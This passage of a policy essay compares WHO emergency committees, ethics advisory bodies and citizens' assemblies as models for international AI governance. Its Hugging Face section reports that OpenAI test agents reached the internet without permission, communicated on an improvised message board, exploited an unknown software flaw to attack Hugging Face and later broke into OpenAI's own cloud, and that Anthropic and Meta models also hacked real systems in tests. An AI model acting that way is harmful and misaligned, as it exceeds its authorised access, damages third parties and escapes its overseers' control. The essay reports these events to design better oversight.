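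Both powers would make seats on the panel more valuable to companies and intelligence services. A member could not reasonably keep a job at Google DeepMind, even if they disclosed it, while having access to a rival's unpublished test results.

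## Advice in an emergency: the World Health Organization's committees

The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack ten weeks afterwards, but an authority facing an AI system that was still causing damage would need advice within days. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has a procedure for getting urgent advice under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country.

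When a dangerous outbreak appears, the Director-General, who heads WHO, picks experts from a standing roster to form an Emergency Committee. They advise on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that could spread disease to other states and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General alone decides, after weighing the committee's advice, the legal definition, the scientific evidence, information from the countries concerned, and the risks to health and travel. The affected country has no veto, and if its government and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General can consult the committee anyway.

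### What a declaration does

A declaration places few obligations on governments. It lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, for example on vaccinating people who have met a patient, but governments may ignore them. Governments have binding duties to report outbreaks, but these apply with or without a declaration. A government that turns away travellers or holds up goods for more than a day must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then only ask it to reconsider (WHO, *Statement on the second meeting*, 2020). Emergency Committee members advised against travel restrictions over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China the next day.

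### A week's delay over COVID-19

The committee had first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January. Its members disagreed, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked them to meet again the next day, after the Chinese authorities announced new containment measures in Wuhan. Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and said the virus was passing from person to person. The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted an emergency declared, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Several others thought it was too early for such an all-or-nothing step. The committee asked for an intermediate level of alert, according to WHO's meeting report (2020). Tedros cited the division when he declined to declare an emergency, The Star (2020) reported.

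On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, about fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and 18 other countries had 83 between them.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by two former heads of government, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the definition by 22 January. Tedros has often replied that he acted when there were fewer than a hundred cases and no deaths outside China. The panel blamed governments more than WHO, and called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. Quicker advice would have saved a week at most, and many governments would probably not have used it.

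### Nine against, six in favour

A divided committee had the opposite effect in 2022, during an outbreak of mpox, a disease related to smallpox that was then called monkeypox. On 23 June the committee advised against declaring an emergency, with eleven members against and three in favour. When it met again on 21 July, nine were against and six in favour. Reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000, in 75 countries and territories. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement.

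At that day's press conference, Tedros said he had to act as a "tie-breaker" (WHO, 2022), although the committee had split nine to six. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, argued that Tedros had not gone against the committee because its members had reached no consensus. By that reasoning, the Director-General could decide either way whenever the experts disagreed, even if only one or two dissented.

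If each member is right 70% of the time and the odds are even beforehand, as in the earlier voting example, a nine-to-six vote against declaring an emergency makes it 12.7 times as likely that there was no emergency as that there was one. Tedros could still reasonably declare one if he thought missing an emergency would be more than 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm. After the June vote, that threshold would have been nearly 880.

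But some members also considered the effects of declaring an emergency. The committee's report (WHO, 2022) lists arguments on both sides. Some opponents said that the disease was rarely severe and that cases were levelling off in some countries. Others feared that a declaration would increase the stigma against gay and bisexual men, who accounted for most cases outside Africa, or create needless demand for vaccines. Those concerns about stigma and vaccines are good reasons to hesitate, but they fall outside the legal definition of an emergency, which concerns the outbreak itself.

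Clare Wenham, who studies global health policy, thought the monkeypox outbreak clearly met the definition of an international emergency. She told Kupferschmidt, in *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, that governments need to trust that the process is the same each time. Tedros had held off declaring an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, when about half the committee was in favour, but declared one over monkeypox in July 2022, when only two-fifths were. He may have learned from COVID-19 that waiting was the worse mistake, but governments could not have predicted his second decision from his first.

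### Swine flu and the advisers' payments

Tedros's predecessor, Margaret Chan, faced the opposite complaint, that she raised the alarm too readily. She declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, in April 2009 and a pandemic on 11 June. Several European governments had contracts to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic, so the announcement was worth a lot of money to drug companies. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

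A year later Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, reported that key scientists who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had never publicly disclosed this. The *BMJ* editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* described one expert who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while receiving consultancy and lecture fees from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. WHO had also kept secret the names of all Emergency Committee members except the chair, to protect the members from outside pressure.

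Chan replied, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Medical Xpress (2010) noted that the investigation offered no direct evidence that the payments had changed WHO's advice. An independent panel led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. The panel criticised WHO for disclosing its advisers' interests too late, and thought that withholding the committee members' names had fed the suspicion that there was something to hide.

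WHO now names the committee's members and asks each of them about conflicts of interest at the meeting. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a different criticism to Cohen and Carter. He said there was no scientific basis for WHO's estimate of 2 billion likely cases, and that WHO had failed to communicate how uncertain it was. Disclosure would not have fixed this problem, because advisers with no ties to industry can also present a guess as a precise estimate.

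### Who convenes, who explains and when powers lapse

Only the Director-General can convene an Emergency Committee, and the process can be very fast. In August 2024 Tedros declared a second mpox emergency on the day its committee first met, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. But in 2014 Chan did not convene a committee on the West African Ebola epidemic until August, more than four months after Guinea had confirmed its outbreak. An AI authority could also let a few committee members, or any state harmed by an incident, call a meeting, since an unnecessary one would take little more than an afternoon.

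After the mpox meeting in July 2022, WHO published the members' arguments but not how many members were on each side. Tedros gave the numbers when a reporter asked. Publishing a count without names would show how divided the experts were and still give individual members some protection from their governments.

The Regulations require the Director-General to send every state the committee's views along with the decision, but they do not require a response to those views. In 2022 Tedros explained his decision at some length but did not directly answer one of the opponents' best arguments, that WHO still rated the global risk as "moderate", as it had in June. An AI authority could require its director to answer the main objections in writing whenever a majority of the experts disagreed with the director's decision.

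Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, but the emergency itself has no expiry date. Tedros ended the second mpox emergency in September 2025, after reissuing its recommendations three times. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations also cannot continue beyond the second annual meeting of WHO's members after a declaration, yet WHO has renewed its polio recommendations for more than a decade. An expiry date is a weak check if the official who holds the power can also renew it.

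### The 2025 amendments

WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They bind every party that did not object in time, so they could take effect without waiting for nearly 200 parliaments to approve them. The United States objected, and it left WHO in January 2026.

The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The text published by the Council of the EU defines it as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt society or the economy. The COVID-19 committee had asked for a level below an emergency, for cases where the evidence was still weak, but the negotiators did not add one.

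The amendments leave the final decision with the Director-General. They create a committee of states to help carry out the Regulations. The WHO resolution adopting them calls for a risk-assessment method to guide future declarations, which could make decisions more consistent, as Wenham wanted. Poorer countries may benefit more from the new financial mechanism, which supporters had sought for many years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

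### The Hugging Face attack as a test of speed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but warning signs began in May. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the last column, we suppose that an international AI body had powers similar to WHO's but could deal directly with companies.

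| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the body could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Warned other developers, if OpenAI had to report such events |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged the agents' activity; staff let the test continue | Convened experts and advised OpenAI to stop the test |
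| 8–13 July | The main attack began, and peaked from 11 July | Very little |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI system | Asked developers to check whether the agents were theirs |
| 19 July | Agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud, and a monitoring tool raised an alert | Advised OpenAI to suspend similar tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and announced it the next day | Advised other developers to check their own tests |
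| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports | Published its own findings |

A committee convened when Hugging Face disclosed the attack would have met too late to prevent it. The best opportunity was on 27 June, eleven days before the main attack began. At WHO's usual speed, experts could have met and given advice within a few days. But OpenAI would have had to tell them about the alert, and its staff did not think the problem serious enough to stop the test.

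WHO's rules partly solve this problem by leaving less to the judgement of whoever has to report. A government must report a single case of smallpox or SARS, even if it is confident the disease is under control. An AI authority could likewise require a report whenever an agent uses the internet without authorization during a test. OpenAI would then have had to report in late May. The authority would receive many reports of harmless events, so its staff would need to sort them before convening the experts.

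After 16 July the urgent question was whose agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. When WHO hears rumours of an outbreak, it can ask the government concerned, which must send a first reply within 24 hours. A similar request to AI developers would have reached OpenAI three days before its agents broke into the company's own cloud. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A search of its logs that day might have exposed the agents, but if the search had missed them, OpenAI could honestly have replied that it knew nothing about the attack.

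By 21 July the public knew who was responsible, and a committee could have turned to similar dangers elsewhere. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Advice to other developers would therefore have been useful. The committee would have had to withhold some details at first, because OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a software tool, and other attackers could have used a description of the flaw before the tool's maker fixed it.

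An international body could also have decided what investigators should examine. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside those dates, and the public learned of them from OpenAI's own report.

Governments had uneven access to information in the meantime. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. Alabama's attorney general had the power to issue a subpoena and did so in August. A foreign government whose citizens used Hugging Face could only request information. The US government might have argued that an attack by one American company's agents on another American company was a domestic matter. WHO's definition suggests a better test, which is whether the event puts other countries at risk, wherever it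 starts.

Advice alone might not have persuaded OpenAI to stop the test on 27 June. The temporary halt on releases suggested earlier could also cover tests. The director of an AI authority could stop a test for three days, and the expert committee would decide on any extension. Shutting down a model already in use could do much more harm than stopping a test, so the director should need the committee's approval first.

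## Committees that advise on ethics

Some members of WHO's monkeypox committee worried about stigma, which the legal definition of an emergency did not allow them to consider. Governments and companies also appoint committees specifically to advise on what ought to be done. Their advice is harder to judge than medical advice because no later measurement can show whether a moral judgement was right, whereas case counts eventually showed how far monkeypox had spread.

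### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several American scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Lilienthal, who now chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked its General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers whether the US should do this. Oppenheimer, who had worked with him on the 1946 plan for international control, chaired the committee.

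Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met in October 1949, and all eight opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) kept its technical findings separate from the members' opinions about what to do. It estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, and that the bomb would be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. The members could not tell whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs.

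Oppenheimer and five others wrote that nobody should ever produce the hydrogen bomb. They mostly weighed consequences, arguing that the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They argued that its use would kill civilians on a vast scale, and that people in an enemy country had the same dignity as anyone else. Fermi and Rabi also made the more practical proposal, to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They expected the United States could detect a foreign test without inspectors.

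Fermi and Rabi's argument reached President Truman in a weaker form. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the Commission's memorandum to Truman, had the committee's advice attached. It reported that Fermi and Rabi would renounce the bomb only if the Soviet Union did too. Their own statement contains no such condition, though the committee's joint report had described the minority view that way. Of the five commissioners, Lilienthal and two others opposed the bomb, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly and build it if the talks failed.

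According to a transcript from the American Presidency Project, Truman told reporters, "I make that decision and nobody else". He complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", though History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he never had much doubt about the outcome. On 31 January 1950 he met Lilienthal, Acheson and the defence secretary for about seven minutes. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. His announcement, in Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), cited his duty to defend the country and did not answer the committee's objections. The committee had wanted to declassify enough about the bomb for a public statement of policy, but Truman told officials to release nothing more without his approval.

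Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which worked on the hydrogen bomb, later judged the committee's opposition basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He thought American atomic bombs would have kept the country safe even if it had waited. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. York and Sakharov were making claims about deterrence and Soviet politics, on which the committee had no special knowledge. One could accept everything Sakharov said and still agree with Fermi and Rabi that building the weapon was wrong.

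The committee handled disagreement among its members less well than it handled the physics. Glenn Seaborg, who was absent, had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should hold back from building the hydrogen bomb, but the report left this out. In 1954 the government reviewed Oppenheimer's security clearance and used his advice against him. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes a lawyer reading back to him a sentence he had signed, which said the bomb should never be produced. The Commission revoked his clearance, citing his character and associations rather than his opinions, but other government advisers had reason to fear that their own advice could be used against them.

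### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

British ministers appointed a more varied committee in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (combining egg and sperm outside the body). Its 16 members included six doctors, several lawyers and social workers, a theologian, and one embryologist, Anne McLaren. The chair, Mary Warnock, was the only philosopher.

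The hardest question was whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on human embryos. Much of the public argument was about when life begins. In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee replied that this question mixes fact with moral judgement, and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. All the members thought an embryo deserved some legal protection, but most thought the benefits of research could sometimes outweigh the embryo's claim to protection.

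The members recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a ridge of cells called the primitive streak appears, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer become identical twins. The members admitted that no one moment stood out biologically. Britain's college of obstetricians had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, and people concerned only with pain could have accepted about 22 days. But the law had to set a precise limit, and the public wanted reassurance that there was one.

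Three members opposed all experiments on embryos. Four others would have allowed them on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The committee therefore backed embryo research by 13 to 3, but creating embryos for it by only 9 to 7. The dissenters published their names and reasons in the same volume. One of them, the neurologist John Marshall, had earlier sat on a papal commission on birth control, whose majority advice Pope Paul VI rejected.

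Parliament was hostile at first, and in February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research (Hammond-Browning 2015, *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*). The bill ran out of time, and scientists campaigned for the next five years. In 1990 Parliament passed a law that closely followed the committee's recommendations. It allowed research up to 14 days and created the licensing body the committee had wanted, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), with a chair from outside medicine and embryo research. Hammond-Browning attributes the reversal largely to unity among scientists and division among their religious opponents. The committee's reasoning gave Parliament a workable compromise but was not enough on its own to change the outcome.

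The three members who opposed all research had predicted that any limit would erode. The 14-day limit held for more than three decades, and many other countries adopted it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. But until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week, so the rule had barely restricted scientists. The HFEA now wants to let individual projects study embryos for up to 28 days, a change that only Parliament can make (PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The campaign group Right To Life UK complains that the HFEA ignored opposition in its consultation. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, but a regulator that goes against the opinions it asked for should explain why.

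### Gene editing and the limits of advice

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators later found that he had forged an ethics approval. WHO responded by forming an international committee of 18 experts. Its chairs were Edwin Cameron, a South African constitutional judge, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US drug regulator.

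At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee advised that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to produce children yet. That July, after a Russian biologist said he wanted to try, Tedros asked every country to forbid it until the world had considered the implications. In its final reports, in July 2021, the committee recommended a global register of gene-editing research, a way to report unethical work, and a framework that governments could adapt for their own laws, but did not propose a treaty.

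WHO cannot inspect laboratories, and a register works only if researchers use it. He Jiankui registered his trial only after implanting the embryos. Enforcement came from China, where a court sentenced him to three years in prison and legislators later made implanting edited embryos a crime. It is hard to tell how much WHO's advice added. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, so at least some investors think the rules may change.

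### Google's nine-day council

Google dissolved its council on AI ethics on 4 April 2019, nine days after naming its members and before it had given any advice. The eight outside members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and a former American diplomat, William Burns. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company with military connections. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew before the council was dissolved.

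James argued in the *Washington Post* that Google needed a range of views. Her critics replied that a council should not seek balance on whether some people deserve equal respect. Warnock's committee lasted two years even though its members disagreed about whether an embryo deserved the protection owed to a child. One difference is that ministers who answered to Parliament had appointed that committee to report in public, whereas Google chose its own advisers without publishing criteria and planned only four meetings in the year. Its advisers would have lent the company credibility with no assurance of anything in return.

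### Is anyone a moral expert?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral expertise is possible. In his view, someone who understands moral concepts, recognises bad arguments, and has time to gather facts and think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. He did not claim that such people are always right, or that they are more virtuous than others.

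David Archard rejected the idea that moral philosophers are moral experts in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He pointed out that philosophers test their theories partly against ordinary moral beliefs, and discard a theory if it implies, for example, that torturing children for fun is acceptable. They therefore rely on the same moral knowledge as everyone else and cannot claim a better source.

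An experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) is some evidence against Singer's view. They gave philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as other people's. But quick answers to puzzles are a poor test of what two years of work can achieve. Members of the Warnock committee reported that the evidence changed their feelings during their work, though they still split 9 to 7 on one of the most important questions.

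Even if Singer is right that some people judge moral questions better than others, a committee would have no reliable way to identify them. People can check a weather forecaster's record to decide whether to trust her, but they can't do this with a moral adviser, because people who disagree about a moral question also disagree about which past answers were correct. An authority should therefore consider an ethicist's arguments but give their vote no extra weight.

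Ethicists can still help by clarifying the options, as Warnock's committee did when it stopped asking when life begins. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the British advisory body that Archard later chaired, went further. Its briefing *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains the competing interests and values without recommending a limit.

They can also expose unstated premises. Suppose engineers propose a model specification that requires an AI system to always obey local law. An ethicist could ask whether the system should then help a government find a dissident. If the engineers say no, they must be relying on another principle, and delegates can ask what it is.

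Finally, ethicists can speak for people whom decision-makers would rather ignore. Fermi and Rabi did this for Soviet civilians during an arms race. Both were physicists, which suggests that advisers don't need a degree in ethics to do this.

### Choosing the members

In all four cases, whoever wanted the advice also controlled the appointments. A president, a health minister or a technology company can get the answer they want by choosing people who already agree with it. An AI authority could divide the nominations among its member states, national academies and organisations that represent affected people, so that no group chooses a majority. Fixed terms would stop the authority from removing members whose advice it disliked.

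Religious and cultural disagreement is harder to represent. A global committee cannot seat every faith, and a Catholic or Muslim member cannot speak for all Catholics or Muslims. Leaders from different faiths can agree on broad principles, and representatives of eleven religions have signed the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). But its principles, such as transparency and inclusion, do not settle what an AI system should tell a child about God.

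Published dissents help because they keep a minority's reasons available to later decision-makers. Another way to handle disagreement is to leave some questions to each country. Warnock's committee thought an international approach should wait until countries had formed their own views, since their moral and legal traditions differed. That could work for what AI systems say about religion, but not for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because one country's choice would expose all the others to the danger.

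Moral arguments often contain predictions that social scientists can test. The six scientists and engineers in Oppenheimer's majority predicted that owning the hydrogen bomb would turn world opinion against the United States, but none of them studied public opinion. Two members of Warnock's committee predicted that a ban on surrogacy agencies would drive couples into riskier private arrangements, and a sociologist could have looked for evidence from other countries. The committee's members also regretted that so few minority groups sent them evidence, and an anthropologist might have explained why. Surveys can also show what the public thinks, though majority approval alone does not make a practice right.

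### Ethics committees for AI

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the most established ethics bodies in this field. Its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology studied AI in 2019, and a group of 24 experts then drafted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Governments revised the text, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021.

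The *Recommendation* is not binding. It opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but China and other states that approved it have kept extensive surveillance systems. It has had more visible influence on countries that were still writing their policies. Dozens of governments have used UNESCO's method to assess how ready they are to govern AI, and Chile revised its national policy in 2024 after completing an assessment. Chile had planned an update anyway, so the revision is only modest evidence of the *Recommendation*'s influence. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

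Companies have continued to form their own councils. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed eight specialists in mental health, child development and technology to advise it on users' well-being. The same day, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously objected to the plan in January. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely later in March, but employees and investors had also raised concerns, so the council's objection may be only part of the reason. The council had no power to stop the feature. The UN's new scientific panel has no such power either, since its mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

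### Four powers

An ethics committee's influence depends partly on what happens when the decider disagrees with it.

| Power | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | General Advisory Committee, 1949 | The decider can ignore it without explanation |
| Duty on the decider to reply | UNESCO's bioethics experts, whose advice a committee of governments must examine and comment on | Vague replies |
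| Power to delay | France, where governments must await a public debate led by the national ethics committee before reforming bioethics law | Harm during the wait |
| Veto | The US Ethics Advisory Board on embryo research | Unelected members decide, or nobody does |

A duty to reply would have required Truman only to say whether he doubted that atomic bombs were a sufficient deterrent or thought that the threat justified a weapon of this kind. Even a secret reply would have given Lilienthal and Congress something definite to dispute.

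A six-month delay would have left time to propose the pledge to Moscow. In hindsight, the United States could have waited that long and still tested first. It tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less advanced one in August 1953. But Truman could not have known this. Also, a committee that could delay him repeatedly would in effect have had a veto.

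Giving an ethics committee a veto can block funding even after the committee ceases to exist, as happened with embryo research in the United States. Federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any research on embryos outside the body before the government could fund it. The board endorsed such research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it had approved a single project. Nobody replaced the board, and the rule blocked funding until 1993, according to Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. Kheriaty opposes embryo research, but a supporter could use the same history to complain that officials withheld funding for more than a decade without having to defend a ban.

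An AI authority could give its ethics committee different powers over different decisions. It seems right to require the authority to reply to the committee's advice on nearly all of them, including changes to the model specification. The committee might also be allowed to delay the publication of a model's weights once, for perhaps 60 days, because the authority could not reverse a mistaken release. It should not be able to delay the shutdown of a system that is causing harm. A veto is harder to justify, since it would let people with no proven moral expertise overrule everyone else. If a proposal threatened a minority's basic rights, the committee could refer it to a court, whose judges would have to apply a law that others had written.

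## Citizens chosen by lot

Whoever appoints an ethics committee can shape its advice by choosing the members. Sortition, the choice of members by lottery, takes that power away. The ancient Athenians filled most public offices by lot. In recent decades governments have revived the method for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question together and recommend an answer. Supporters trust these people, who are not expected to be experts, because as a group they resemble the public and have had time to think about the question.

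### How an assembly works

A simple lottery would represent the public poorly because most people turn down the invitation. When committees of the British Parliament wanted a citizens' assembly on climate in 2019, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and only 1,748 people said they could come. Volunteers tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than other people, so organisers usually hold a second lottery. They set targets for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and a computer randomly selects a group of volunteers that meets them, a method called stratified sampling. The political scientist Baobao Zhang planned to use the same two steps to recruit Americans for an assembly on AI, as she explains in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*.

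Stratified sampling cannot correct for traits that nobody measures. For example, an assembly may have the right number of people without degrees but include only those who enjoy spending their weekends discussing politics.

The members first read a briefing and question experts. They then compare the options in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the discussion going, and finally draft recommendations and vote on them. DemocracyNext, a group that campaigns for such assemblies, favours seeking common ground that a supermajority can accept, according to its statement *AI governance*. A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, produces no joint recommendations. Its members answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions, and the organisers report how the answers changed.

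The size of the group matters too. Suppose 55% of the world's people would oppose the release of a model if they had time to study it. A random group of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of producing a majority in favour. With 1,000 members, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

### Influence before and after the draw

Choosing members by lot prevents a company from winning them over years before an important vote, as it could with diplomats, because nobody knows who will be drawn. To have an average of one bribed member among 100 drawn from the whole world, the company would have to bribe 1% of humanity before the draw.

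This protection ends once the names are known. *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve two-year terms and choose constitutions for AI systems (documents much like model specifications). Two years would give lobbyists plenty of time to get to know the members. The council would not draft constitutions but pick three from a pool, and some of the candidates would come from the AI companies. AI experts in government and industry would also write the council's training materials. A company could therefore have a good deal of influence without approaching any members.

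Facilitators can steer a group by deciding who speaks next and which remarks go into the summary. AI systems may take over part of this job. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that they could make consultation more representative and let governments take in far more opinions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It used people's opinions to write a statement for the group to endorse, and participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The result is useful, but an assembly shouldn't rely on a Google model to summarise its views when it is deciding whether Google can release a model.

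### The Global Assembly of 2021

Campaigners and researchers held the first global citizens' assembly in 2021, on climate change. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, on 24 June they drew 100 points on the globe using NASA data on population density, so more crowded regions were more likely to be chosen. Near each point, a community organisation found candidates by knocking on doors and stopping people in the street. A second draw then produced a group balanced by age, gender, education and views on climate change, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

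Of the 100 members, 60% came from Asia and 17% from Africa, half were women, and 70% earned $10 a day or less, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. No parliament or UN meeting has a similar makeup. But 100 seats are very few for the whole world. There is only one member for every 82 million people, so Barbados would get a seat about once in 290 assemblies on average. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future.

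The selection of people was less random than the selection of locations. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that community organisations had to improvise in villages where everybody knew everybody and in places where crime made it unwise to stop strangers. Their evaluation drew on 48 interviews, surveys of the members and observation of the sessions. Nicole Curato had also chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but her team still criticised the assembly.

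The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. English was the common language, and local hosts or translators interpreted for members who did not speak it. Translation quality varied, which may have kept some members from saying all they meant. Others dealt with power cuts, poor connections or streets that were unsafe after dark. Even so, 98 of the 100 finished, helped by a support team of more than 50 people, according to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide.

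A committee of nine experts chose the question of how people could respond fairly and effectively to "the climate and ecological crisis". It also wrote the briefing booklet, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. The question presupposed a crisis, although 32% of the members had been sceptical about that when they joined. Yet in the discussions they studied, Curato and colleagues very rarely heard members doubt climate change or criticise economic growth. Good evidence may have persuaded the doubters, but members had little chance to question the experts, most of whom appeared in recorded talks, and many members treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates.

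On 1 November, participants including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo read out a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that they asked governments to limit warming to 1.5°C. Guterres had praised the project, but no government had promised to act on its advice. The members also kept meeting until 18 December, five weeks after the conference closed. Curato and colleagues concluded that the assembly had become a potential player in climate politics but had shown how hard it is to influence UN institutions. Any influence would have been hard to detect because governments had already endorsed the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement.

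### The next assembly, and a proposal for AI

*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) based its case for a global AI assembly on a permanent institution that campaigners were then setting up, with climate as its first subject. A new assembly of 105 people began work on food and climate change on 17 January 2026, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Its organisers asked what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share and eat food. The words "if any" let members answer that no change is needed, which the 2021 question had not allowed.

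The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so each hunter needs only to be confident that the others will stay. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments need verification and a witness they all trust. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' own thresholds will not reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent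 of both companies and states might.

The comparison with a stag hunt fails if one government thinks a lead in AI would let it dominate the others, because it would then prefer to pursue that lead even if the others cooperated. An assembly would also depend on inspectors to tell it what was happening in the data centres. And a Chinese member who doubted her government's claims might not feel free to say so.

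Time is another difficulty. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues for meetings in many countries leading up to a global assembly, ideally with local referendums, but says there may not be enough years left to do this.

### What people have been asked about AI

No global assembly has yet considered AI. The exercises so far have been smaller or less deliberative, and none was binding on a government or a company.

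| Exercise | Participants | Organisers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | Online voting on one another's proposals |
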